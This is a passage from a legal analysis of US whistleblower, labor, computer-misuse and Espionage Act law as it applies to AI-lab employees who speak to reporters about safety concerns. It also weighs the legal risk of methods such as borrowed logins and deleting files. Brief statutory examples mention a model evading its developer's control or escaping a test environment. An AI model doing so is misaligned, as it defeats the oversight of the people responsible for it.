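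| New York Labor Law § 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in Illinois | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public | Government agencies, official proceedings, supervisors, officers and directors |
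| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and company investigators |

None of the recipients listed in the table's last column are reporters. The SEC rule has the narrowest set of recipients, but it applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

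Section 1102.5 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation, even if she turns out to be wrong. However, it does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. If she attaches a model's architecture to her report, the company can argue that this exception applies. She would avoid that argument by describing the violation in her own words.

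#### California's SB 53

SB 53, the 2025 law that created section 1107.1, sets a high threshold for reports of dangers that break no law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Sayidali and colleagues think this threshold is too high for a field with such uncertain risks.

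The law also covers only some employees. A safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is probably covered, but an engineer who comes across the same results while working on the company's billing system probably is not. The engineer may have another option. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because such a statement would violate the law, any employee in California with reasonable cause to suspect one can report it to the state under section 1102.5.

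The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and, each month, tell the person who made a report what the company is doing about it. An employee who gets no useful answer can go to the attorney general, but the law sets no deadline after which she may go to a newspaper.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section like the one in California's SB 53, so employees there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740. Section 740 is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because a "substantial and specific danger" need not threaten 50 people. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most other states protect only reports of lawbreaking, and New York is the exception. Illinois has used wording similar to New York's since January 2025. New York employees normally have to make a good-faith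 effort to notify their employer before they go to a public body, but the law excuses them in some cases, such as when they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act could change part of this. It would replace the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). California's whistleblower protections came in the same bill as its frontier rules, so employees would need to check whether the final act displaced those protections too.

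### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

US Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect someone who reports a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" from AI, even if no one has broken the law. It would cover an employee who warned a regulator that a model could escape its test environment, if she reasonably believed the danger was serious and the company was not dealing with it.

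An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, and an arbitration clause could not keep her out of court.

The bill would not protect an employee for talking to the press. It protects "providing information" to recipients similar to those in Sarbanes-Oxley. It omits the language about causing information to be provided, which Tides and Neumann relied on, so their argument would be even weaker under the bill.

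Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. Any single lawmaker can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them.

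The bill would normally go through the Senate's health, education and labor committee, which has jurisdiction over it. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had still not finished the defense bill in mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

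Grassley's bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. The bill has had Democratic sponsors from the start, so someone may well reintroduce it. A sponsor who wanted to protect press sources would have to rewrite its list of recipients.

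### The right to discuss working conditions

Labor law provides the main legal protection for talking to reporters. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935 gives employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for their "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court confirmed that they can do this through channels outside the workplace. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, has long treated the press as one of those channels.

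For example, in 2006 technicians who installed DirecTV equipment in Orlando went to a local television station after their employer, MasTec, began docking their pay if they did not connect enough receivers to customers' phone lines. They said that managers had encouraged them to mislead customers about why the connection was needed. At DirecTV's urging, MasTec fired technicians who appeared in the broadcast. The Board held that this was illegal, and a federal appeals court agreed in *DirecTV v. NLRB* (2016). The story about misleading customers embarrassed both companies, but it grew out of a dispute about pay.

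An AI employee who wanted the same protection would have to meet several conditions.

**The employee must not be a supervisor.** The National Labor Relations Act excludes anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, fire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees in the employer's interest. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make and carry out company policy. Job titles do not determine who is excluded. A research engineer with no staff would usually qualify for protection, but the head of a safety team might not.

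**The employee must act with or for other employees.** This can mean speaking for colleagues, trying to start a group effort, or pursuing a shared complaint. Someone who calls a reporter about a purely personal grievance is not protected.

**The employee's disclosure must concern pay, hours or other working conditions.** She must also make that connection to working conditions clear. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), technicians in a contract dispute with a Charlotte television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programs without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court held that the station could fire them for disloyalty.

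**She can lose protection by lying or by attacking the company's product too harshly.** The Act does not protect statements that she knows are false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. Courts disagree about how much harsh but honest criticism it allows. Workers at Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minnesota campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. The Board ruled that the franchise owner could not fire them. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), the full Eighth Circuit overturned that part of the ruling because the posters attacked the safety of the food, even though they mentioned the sick leave dispute. A safety researcher who told the public that her employer's model might kill people should expect the same objection.

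The National Labor Relations Act protects talk about salaries and schedules even if the company marks them confidential, but it does not protect disclosing trade secrets such as technical designs. An employee can also lose her protection by taking files from a location she had no permission to access.

#### Company rules on talking to the press

The NLRA also limits the rules an employer can set. In *LA Specialty Produce* (2019), even a Board with a Republican majority held that a company may decide who speaks to the media on its behalf but may not forbid employees to speak to reporters for themselves about their working conditions. Boeing's old policy on press inquiries would be hard to defend under that decision. Tides and Neumann relied only on Sarbanes-Oxley in their appeal, so the Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider whether the policy violated the NLRA.

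In *Stericycle* (2023), a Board with a Democratic majority made it easier to challenge vague rules. Under its test, a rule is unlawful if an employee who depends on her job could reasonably read it as restricting her rights, unless the employer shows that a narrower rule would not meet its needs. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the same Board held that an employer may not even offer ordinary employees a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement would have been clearly open to challenge under that decision, at least for staff who were not supervisors. New Board majorities often reverse earlier tests, so an employee would need to confirm that both decisions still stand before relying on them.

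An employee cannot take an NLRA claim to court herself. She has to file a charge with the Board within six months, and its general counsel, whom the president appoints, decides whether to pursue it. If the Board rules for her, it can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and to withdraw an unlawful rule. Courts do not enforce contract terms that the Act forbids, so labor law can also help her against a breach of contract claim.

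### Whether AI safety is a working condition

A safety researcher's complaint is often about danger to the public rather than to her or her colleagues, and the closest Board decision is unfavorable to her. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline because their nursing home had become dangerously hot for its patients. The Board held that the NLRA did not protect the call because the nurses were concerned about the patients, not their own working conditions. A researcher who tells a reporter that a model could help someone build a weapon has much the same problem.

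She has a better argument when the danger affects how she does her job. In *Valley Hospital Medical Center* (2007), the Board protected a nurse who publicly criticized a hospital's staffing, partly because having too few nurses affected staff as well as patients. By the same reasoning, safety researchers could complain publicly that managers had cut a two-week test to three days, made them work through the weekend, or punished colleagues who refused to approve the results. These complaints are about the researchers' work, even if the reporter is more interested in the model.

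Researchers could also argue that assessing danger is their work, so overruling their assessments changes their working conditions. This argument goes further than the nursing cases, where the Board separated patients' welfare from nurses' own even though looking after patients is a nurse's job. A Board that wanted to protect AI employees could accept the argument, but an employee who relied on it would be risking their career.

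### California's rule on working conditions

California has a simpler rule. Section 232.5 of its Labor Code forbids employers to require employees to keep quiet about "working conditions", or to fire or discipline them for disclosing information about them. The section does not specify who may receive the information, so an employee can give it to a reporter. It also covers employees who act alone and does not exclude supervisors, so it can protect a team leader whom the NLRA leaves out.

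The section does not define working conditions, and it says that it is not intended to permit employees to disclose proprietary information or trade secrets without the employer's consent. A company would cite this exception whenever a disclosure involved a model. "Proprietary" is vague, but a court could not read it to cover everything inside a company without making the rest of the section useless.

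Google employees used section 232.5 to attack the company's confidentiality rules, which they said stopped them from discussing their work with almost anyone, including the press. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), a California appeals court rejected Google's argument that federal labor law displaced their claims. Google later agreed to settle the case for $27 million. The settlement did not resolve how to distinguish information about working conditions from proprietary information.

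Together, section 232.5 and Government Code section 12964.5, which limits contracts that hide unlawful acts in the workplace, give an employee a reasonable defense if she talks to a newspaper about harassment, unpaid overtime or retaliation against colleagues. They are much less certain to protect her if she talks about a model's abilities.

### State laws that can cover the press

A few states go further than California. The clearest example is Connecticut, where section 31-51q forbids private employers to discipline an employee for speech that the First Amendment or the state constitution protects, as long as the speech does not substantially interfere with her work or her working relationship with the employer. In effect, it gives employees of private companies some of the speech rights that government employees have. The speech has to concern a matter of public interest, which the safety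 of a powerful AI model surely does.

In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the Connecticut Supreme Court applied this law to a manager who had complained internally that his firm had overvalued its properties. It held that the state constitution can protect even what employees say as part of their jobs, if it concerns serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. An AI researcher in Connecticut could cite the case after talking to a reporter. Her employer would argue that leaking confidential information destroys a working relationship, and the statute's wording lends that argument considerable support. The law also covers only discipline and dismissal, so the company could still sue her over a trade secret.

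Other states have laws that do not specify who must receive the report. Oregon's section 659A.199 protects an employee who in good faith "reported information" that she believes is evidence of a violation of law. Tennessee forbids employers to fire someone solely for refusing to stay silent about illegal activities. A source could argue that either law covers disclosures to a newspaper, and the reasoning in *Tides* would be less of an obstacle because these laws do not list recipients. But both laws concern only violations of law. In *UL v. Callington*, Judge Wood also refused to find a public policy that protected a leak to The New York Times, which suggests that courts may be reluctant to read such laws broadly.

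These laws matter less to AI employees than their wording suggests, because most safety staff at the leading American labs work in California. A remote employee in Connecticut or Oregon may be better protected than her colleagues in San Francisco, unless a court decides that another state's law governs her job.

### Disclosure A and the right to speak to reporters

In disclosure A, a researcher told a reporter that managers had overruled staff objections to a release. Neither section 1102.5 nor section 1107.1 would protect her job, even if the release was illegal and catastrophically dangerous, because neither covers reports to journalists. Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect her either, whether or not her employer was publicly traded.

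Labor law might help, depending on what she said. Suppose her team had asked together for two more weeks of testing, and managers had refused and told them to approve the model by Monday. If she described this to the reporter on the team's behalf, and had no authority over her colleagues, she would have a serious claim under the NLRA. Even if she had acted alone or ran the team, she could also argue that she was disclosing working conditions under section 232.5.

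If she said only that the staff thought the model was too dangerous to release, she would probably lose under the NLRA, because the Board would likely see this as a dispute about the product. Section 232.5 would give her a somewhat better chance. She could argue that having a manager override her professional judgment is a working condition, and that she revealed nothing technical. The company would reply that the timing of a release is a business decision, and that staff comments about it in internal meetings are proprietary. No California decision discussed here settles which side would win.

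## How the material was obtained: computer-misuse law

Computer-misuse laws deal with how a person accesses, copies or destroys data. A researcher who tells a reporter what she remembers from a meeting, as in disclosure A, normally breaks none of them, although she may break her confidentiality agreement. If she copies a file for the reporter, she may face a claim over the copying even if the file contains no trade secret and the newspaper never prints it.

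Two statutes matter most to an AI employee in California. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law from 1986, mainly targets people who access a computer, or part of one, without the right to do so. California Penal Code § 502 also covers people who were allowed to open a file but not to copy it. Prosecutors can bring charges under either law, and the computer's owner can sue under either, as BofI did unsuccessfully against Erhart.

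### Two ways to break the CFAA

The main offense is in section 1030(a)(2), reproduced in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*. A person commits it if she intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. She acts without authorization if she has no right to use the computer at all, and exceeds authorized access if she may use it but obtains information on it that she is "not entitled so to obtain". The law covers at least every computer that connects to the internet, which includes an AI company's laptops and file servers.

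A current employee with a work login already has authorized access, so a dispute over her leak usually depends on whether she exceeded that access. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether an employee exceeded her access by using her login for a purpose her employer had forbidden.

### *Van Buren v. United States*

The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) settled that disagreement. In an FBI sting, a man offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a license plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search with his own login, although his training had taught him not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

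The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Much of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion concerns the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that the phrase covered information a person was not allowed to obtain in the particular circumstances, including for a forbidden purpose. Barrett held that "so" refers only to the method the statute has just described, using a computer that one is authorized to access. It therefore matters only whether the person's computer access extends to the information. An employee violates the CFAA if she takes a file from a folder she has no access to, but not if she takes one for a forbidden purpose from a folder she may open.

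The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" because a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area within it. It also noted that the original 1984 law covered people who used their access for unauthorized purposes, and that Congress removed that language in 1986. On the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be a criminal. Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that property law generally forbids the unlawful use of someone's property as well as unlawful entry.

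Under the ruling, a bad motive alone does not make a press source liable under section 1030(a)(2). A researcher whose job gives her access to a slide deck does not violate the section by opening it, even if she opens it only to send it to a newspaper.

### Limits that exist only in a policy

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can close a gate, or whether a contract or company policy can too. Suppose an AI company keeps incident reports in a folder that every employee's login can open, but its handbook says that only the incident team may enter. For a researcher on another team, the gate would be open if only technical limits count, but closed if the handbook counts too. A commentary on Lawfare pointed out that the next footnote seems to favor the technical view, because it suggests that what matters may be authentication, in which a system checks a user's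 credentials.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled in employees' favor in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025). Nicole Durenleau, a compliance manager at a debt-collection firm, was at home with COVID in January 2021 when she needed a password to renew one of the firm's licenses. She gave her login to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who used it at the office to open a spreadsheet of Durenleau's passwords. The next day Badaczewski emailed her the whole spreadsheet. Company policy forbade employees to share passwords, and the firm sued both Durenleau and Badaczewski.

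The court ruled for the two women. In a passage quoted in NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025), it compared the firm's policies to road signs telling them to turn around, but said that "the gates were up." According to Mondaq's *Gates Down*, the rule protects employees who enter systems they are normally authorized to use, but not those who hack into systems they are not authorized to use. On March 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the firm's appeal, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026).

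That refusal did not endorse the ruling, which does not bind courts in California. Since 2012, the Ninth Circuit has distinguished limits on access from limits on use. A handbook rule that bars a researcher from a folder altogether looks more like a limit on access, so it may have effect under the CFAA for a California employee.

Federal prosecutors have adopted a policy close to the Third Circuit's view. Under *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the Justice Department's manual, they will not charge someone with exceeding authorized access unless computer code or configuration divides the system into areas and she knowingly enters one that is always off limits to her. They must also be prepared to prove more than that she later misused information she was allowed to obtain.

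The policy has limits that matter to a source. A comment in it leaves a narrow exception for contracts and workplace policies that prohibit someone from opening particular files under any circumstances, which could describe the rule about the incident folder. The technical barrier also does not have to work, so a researcher who gets around a badly configured lock could still face charges. Under the policy, prosecutors should decline cases about good-faith security research, but this covers testing for or fixing security flaws, not collecting evidence for a newspaper. The department last updated the policy in May 2022 and can change it again, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court.

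### Borrowed logins and access after leaving

David Nosal's two appeals show the difference between misusing access and not having it. Nosal left the recruiting firm Korn/Ferry to start a competitor and asked former colleagues to send him confidential information from its computers. Their jobs allowed them to open that information. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that the colleagues had broken only a rule about how they could use the information, and it upheld the dismissal of the charges against Nosal that were based on their access.

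Other charges concerned the use of Korn/Ferry's database after Nosal's associates had also left and the firm had withdrawn their access. They got in with the login of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there. The Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction on those charges in *United States v. Nosal* (2016). Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented because he feared the ruling would make ordinary password sharing a crime. A Harvard Law Review comment, *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)* (2017), describes the decision as affirming the conviction of a former employee who used another employee's password.

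Nosal's assistant shared her login willingly, but that did not help him, because she had no power to let former employees back into the system. Badaczewski, by contrast, still worked for her firm and was fetching Durenleau's own document for her. A source who borrows a colleague's login to open a folder that her own login cannot open is closer to Nosal's associates, even if she still works for the company.

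A former employee also takes a legal risk if she uses a work account that the company forgot to close. In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), the Ninth Circuit treated it as undisputed that using an old work login after leaving would be access without authorization. The Justice Department will not argue that a contract automatically ended someone's access, but it will rely on an express withdrawal of access that the person received and understood. An exit letter telling the employee that her access had ended would be good evidence of such a withdrawal.

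### California's computer-access statute

Section 502(c)(2) of the California Legislature's *CA Penal Code § 502* (2024) applies to anyone who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data". The data does not have to be a trade secret. The definition of data includes data "presented on a display device", so photographing a work screen with a personal phone could count as copying.

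The broadest reading of these words comes from the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Christensen* (2016), which amended an August 2015 decision. Anthony Pellicano, a private investigator, had paid a Los Angeles police officer to look people up in police databases. An associate of his paid telephone company employees for technical information that helped Pellicano tap phones. The officer had a valid login, and prosecutors did not try to prove that the phone company employee at the center of the computer charges had opened anything she was not allowed to.

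The court threw out the CFAA convictions because the jury might have convicted the defendants only for misusing information. But it upheld their identity theft convictions, which could be based on an intent to violate California's section 502. It held that a person can violate section 502 by logging in with a valid password and then taking, copying or using the information improperly. It reasoned that the words "without permission" would otherwise be redundant, because a hacker never has permission to enter.

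The statute exempts acts within the scope of an employee's lawful employment, meaning acts "reasonably necessary" to perform a work assignment. The exception covers a researcher who copies test results into a report for her manager, but she would struggle to argue that copying them for a newspaper was part of her assignment. The Ninth Circuit said it would have rejected this defense if the police officer and the phone company employee had raised it.

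### Disagreement over employees with valid logins

A California appeals court read section 502 more narrowly in *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007). A police officer had used a police database to look up celebrities and friends out of curiosity. The court held that he had not violated section 502, because the statute describes access in terms that suggest hacking. It also considered his searches within the scope of his employment, even though he had no proper reason for them.

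Other California decisions favor employers. In *People v. Hawkins* (2002), a man had copied his employer's source code to start a competing business, and the court treated him as having accessed the data. In *Gilbert v. City of Sunnyvale* (2005), another court cited section 502 when it upheld the dismissal of a police officer who had given an outsider the results of his database searches.

Blavin (2015) wrote that *Christensen* had upset what lawyers saw as established precedent, and Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* notes that the Ninth Circuit acknowledged the split. A federal court cannot settle the meaning of a California statute, and the California Supreme Court had never ruled on what "access" means in section 502(c)(2) when the Ninth Circuit decided *Christensen*.

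A more recent state decision suggests some caution about applying the law too broadly. Diana Teran had reviewed disciplinary records as an adviser to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. In 2021, after moving to the district attorney's office, she sent a colleague court rulings about several deputies. State prosecutors charged her with felonies under section 502 for using the sheriff's data without permission.

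In *Teran v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2025), prosecutors argued that an employee could violate section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's computer-crime law, even by remembering something from an old work email and telling a new employer about it years later. The California Court of Appeal ordered the case dismissed. It refused to treat section 502 as a "non-disclosure agreement backed by criminal penalties" and noted that employers can already sue over unauthorized disclosures.

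The holding covers only public court records, so it would not protect someone who copied a confidential slide deck. But its reasoning helps a source who tells a reporter what she remembers. Without that reasoning, a prosecutor could argue that she was making "use" of data she had once seen on a work screen.

### *xAI v. Li* and Apple's claims about Chang Liu

Two recent lawsuits illustrate the choices a technology company has. Both concern competitors, not the press.

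xAI's suit against Xuechen Li included a claim under section 502. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system and deleted logs to hide it. This kind of allegation suits the California statute, because on the *Christensen* reading a company does not have to prove that an employee broke into anything. xAI could bring much the same claim against an employee who copied files for a reporter.

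In July 2026 Apple accused Chang Liu of accessing its information after leaving the company. Access after leaving is often a stronger basis for a computer-misuse claim than copying by a current employee, but Apple brought trade secret and contract claims instead. A computer-misuse claim might still have succeeded, but a company that can prove a trade secret and a breach of contract may gain little by also arguing over whether the access was authorized. The computer-misuse claim would be more useful if a leaked file contained no trade secret.

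### Five ways to obtain or destroy a file

The table gives the likely result for a California employee in each situation. In the first four, she copies the file for a reporter.

| What she did | CFAA | California § 502 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the file in the course of her work | No violation, under *Van Buren* | Probably a violation under *Christensen*, but state courts disagree |
| Found it in an open folder outside her role | Unsettled if only a policy kept her out | Probably a violation under *Christensen*, with a weaker employment defense |
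| Entered a restricted folder with a colleague's login | Probably a violation | Probably a violation |
| Used an old account after leaving | Probably a violation if she knew her access had ended | Probably a violation |
| Deleted company files | A violation if she intentionally damaged data without authorization | A violation if she knowingly did it without permission |

A colleague who lends her login may also be liable, because Section 502 forbids knowingly helping someone gain access in violation of the section. A first offense that causes no damage carries only a fine of up to $1,000.

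A valid login is a much weaker defense when an employee deletes files. Another CFAA provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A), covers anyone who knowingly sends a command to a computer and intentionally causes damage without authorization. Damage includes making data unavailable. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), a federal appeals court let a company sue an employee who had run a secure-erasure program on his work laptop before returning it. Federal prosecutors would probably decline a case that involved only copying, but a source who also wipes company files to hide the leak could face a more serious case.

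In 1999 California lawmakers narrowed the employment exception so that an employee whose job included deleting files could not maliciously destroy a whole database and then claim that she was only doing her work.

### Penalties and civil claims

The two laws also differ on punishment and on what a company needs in order to sue. This table covers the main access and copying offenses.

| | CFAA § 1030(a)(2) | California § 502(c)(2) |
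|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison term for a first offense | One year, or five in more serious cases | One year as a misdemeanor, three as a felony |
| Loss needed to sue | Usually at least $5,000 within a year | Any damage or loss |
| Time limit for suing | Two years from the act or discovery of the damage | Three years from the act or discovery of the damage, whichever is later |
| What the company can recover | Usually economic damages only, plus court orders | Compensatory damages and court orders, possibly with attorney fees and punitive damages |

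The CFAA's five-year maximum applies if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain, if the information was worth more than $5,000, or if the person acted to further another crime or civil wrong. An unpaid source can usually deny the first, but a prosecutor could easily argue that a new model's architecture was worth more than $5,000. Intentional deletion under section 1030(a)(5)(A) carries up to ten years for a first offense if it causes at least $5,000 in losses or certain other serious harms. Otherwise, the maximum is usually one year.

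The $5,000 threshold for a civil claim is harder to meet than it sounds, because the company cannot count the value of its secret to a competitor. The CFAA defines loss as costs such as responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring data, which *Van Buren* described as technological harms. A company that hired investigators after an intrusion would argue that their bill counted. The employee could answer that paying to identify a newspaper's source has nothing to do with repairing a computer.

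In California, the company can recover what it reasonably spent checking whether anyone altered or deleted its data, with no minimum. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, fraud or oppression, which might be hard to prove against someone who was trying to warn the public.

Neither statute has an exception for disclosures in the public interest, and the immunity in section 1833(b) does not excuse unlawful access. Section 502 does exempt employee activities that labor law protects, which might help a researcher who copied her own team's work schedule to support a complaint about hours.

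### Disclosures B and C

In disclosure B, the researcher had the slide deck for her work, so she has a strong defense under the CFAA but still faces a real claim under section 502. Her employer would cite *Christensen* and argue that she had permission to read the deck but not to copy it for a newspaper. She could cite *Chrisman*, but she did more than look at data out of curiosity. Removing the architecture slides would help her much less here than in a trade secret case, because section 502 also covers data that is not secret.

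Her legal risk in disclosure C depends on how she got into the restricted folder. If her own login opened it because someone had set the permissions wrongly, the result under the CFAA would be uncertain. Companies sometimes leave people with access they should not have, as Jasmine Wang said OpenAI did with an executive's email. A researcher who reported the mistake and stayed out of the folder would be in a much better position than one who noticed it and went looking for documents.

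If the researcher used a colleague's login because her own did not work, she probably violated the CFAA, and the failed login would help prove that she knew the folder was off limits. Either way, copying the incident report also exposes her to a section 502 claim. She would have avoided both claims if a colleague on the incident team had told her what happened and she had repeated it to the reporter from memory, though that would still have broken her confidentiality agreement.

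## Government contracts: classified and controlled information

An AI company's contract with the Defense Department does not make the company's own information classified. Most of its staff never work on the contract, and they face about the same legal risk in talking to a reporter as they would at a company with no government customers. But an employee who has learned government secrets can go to prison for describing them to a reporter, even if she copies nothing and her employer does not object.

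Classified information is information the government has formally marked as needing protection for national security. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone else produced for it. Tests a lab runs on its own model for its own purposes do not normally qualify, but a report the lab writes about the same model for a military customer might.

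Nuclear weapons are an exception. The government has long read the Atomic Energy Act as restricting information about their design from the moment anyone creates it, in or out of government, though courts have barely tested that reading. A safety researcher whose model produces a credible weapon design could therefore break the law by showing it to a reporter, even though the model belongs to her employer.

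### Which AI developers do defense work

In mid-2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security. Anthropic also built versions of its Claude models for agencies that handle classified information. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the department run its models on classified networks.

Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 because it would not lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. That June, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that many readers took the memorandum to be aimed at Anthropic, but that the National Security Agency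 reportedly kept its access to the company's Claude Mythos model under a waiver.

The government does not publish a full list of classified AI work, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which agreements were in effect in December 2026. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for instance, was due to end in July 2026. For an individual employee, the list matters less than whether she has received government secrets.

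Staff who do no defense work could still receive classified information through government testing. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Submission is formally voluntary. The order also directed the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking these models, with the NSA acting for the Defense Department.

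Submitting a model for government testing does not classify the model or the company's earlier test results, but the government could classify its test questions and the model's scores on them. Suppose a lab's own tests show that a model can break into the control systems of power stations, and a classified government test then finds the same thing. A researcher who knows only the lab's result has no government secret to leak. A colleague who has seen both results takes a bigger risk by talking to the press, because she may later have to show which test she was describing.

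### How an employee comes under secrecy law

A company cannot do classified work until the government grants it a facility clearance, a decision that the company as a whole can be trusted with secrets. A government agency or an existing contractor has to sponsor the company, which cannot apply on its own. The contract includes a security specification that identifies which parts of the work are classified.

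The company then nominates the employees who need access. The government investigates each employee's background, finances and foreign contacts and decides whether to grant a personnel clearance at the confidential, secret or top secret level. Normally only US citizens qualify, which rules out many AI researchers.

The employee signs Standard Form 312, a confidentiality agreement with the government, before she sees any classified information. It covers classified information, marked or unmarked, including what she hears in conversation. She promises not to give it to anyone unless she has verified that the person is authorized to receive it, or the responsible agency has given her written permission. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she has to check with an authorized official before disclosing it. The promise still applies after she leaves the job.

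Even with a top secret clearance, an employee gets only the information she needs for her work.

An employee who has a clearance but has not yet used it knows no secrets to leak. An employee without a clearance can still commit a crime. For example, a cleared colleague might carelessly tell her which military unit is using the model, and she might repeat it to a reporter. Although she never signed Form 312, the Espionage Act also applies to people who were never supposed to have the information.

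### What the Espionage Act forbids

The main provision is section 793 of Title 18. Subsection (d) applies to people who lawfully have national defense information, and subsection (e) to people who have it without authorization. Both make it a crime to willfully pass the information to someone not entitled to receive it, such as a reporter. Keeping documents can also be a crime. Each offense carries a maximum of ten years in prison.

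National defense information is a wider category than classified information, because the Espionage Act's provisions on it do not mention classification markings. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly, as covering the armed forces and related activities of national preparedness. Lower courts have since required prosecutors to show that the government closely held the information. Some also require proof that disclosure could damage the United States or help an enemy. A "secret" stamp is strong but not conclusive evidence on both points.

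The prosecutor also has to prove that the defendant acted willfully, which generally means that she knew her conduct was unlawful. Someone who has signed Form 312 and attended the security training will find that hard to deny.

The Act gives one further protection to a source who speaks from memory. If the information is not in a document or other physical item, prosecutors must show that she had "reason to believe" it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Judges have disagreed about how much this requirement adds. In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), a case against two lobbyists, a federal trial judge in Virginia required prosecutors to show bad faith, meaning a purpose to harm the country or aid a foreign government. In *United States v. Kiriakou* (2012), another judge on the same court refused to require this in the prosecution of a former CIA officer who had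 talked to journalists. An AI researcher with a security clearance looks more like the CIA officer, since she too has been trained in what secrets are and why they matter.

Section 798 is narrower and covers classified information about codes and the interception of communications. It applies to anyone who knowingly and willfully discloses or publishes such information, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the person had reason to expect harm. The maximum sentence is again ten years. This section matters most to staff who support the NSA. If one of them told a newspaper that the agency had used her company's model to break a foreign government's encryption, she would probably violate Section 798.

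### Why a good motive has not been a defense

In a contract case, a judge may weigh the employer's interest in secrecy against the public interest, but neither section 793 nor section 798 provides for this. "Willfully" concerns whether the defendant knew her act was unlawful, so an act can be willful even if she believed she was doing the right thing.

In the 1980s, the government prosecuted Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, under the Espionage Act for sending classified satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a British defense magazine. He argued that Congress had written the Act for spies, not for people who leak to the press. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, rejected that argument and his First Amendment defense. *Bartnicki v. Vopper* would not have protected him either, because it applied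 to people who had played no part in the original illegal act.

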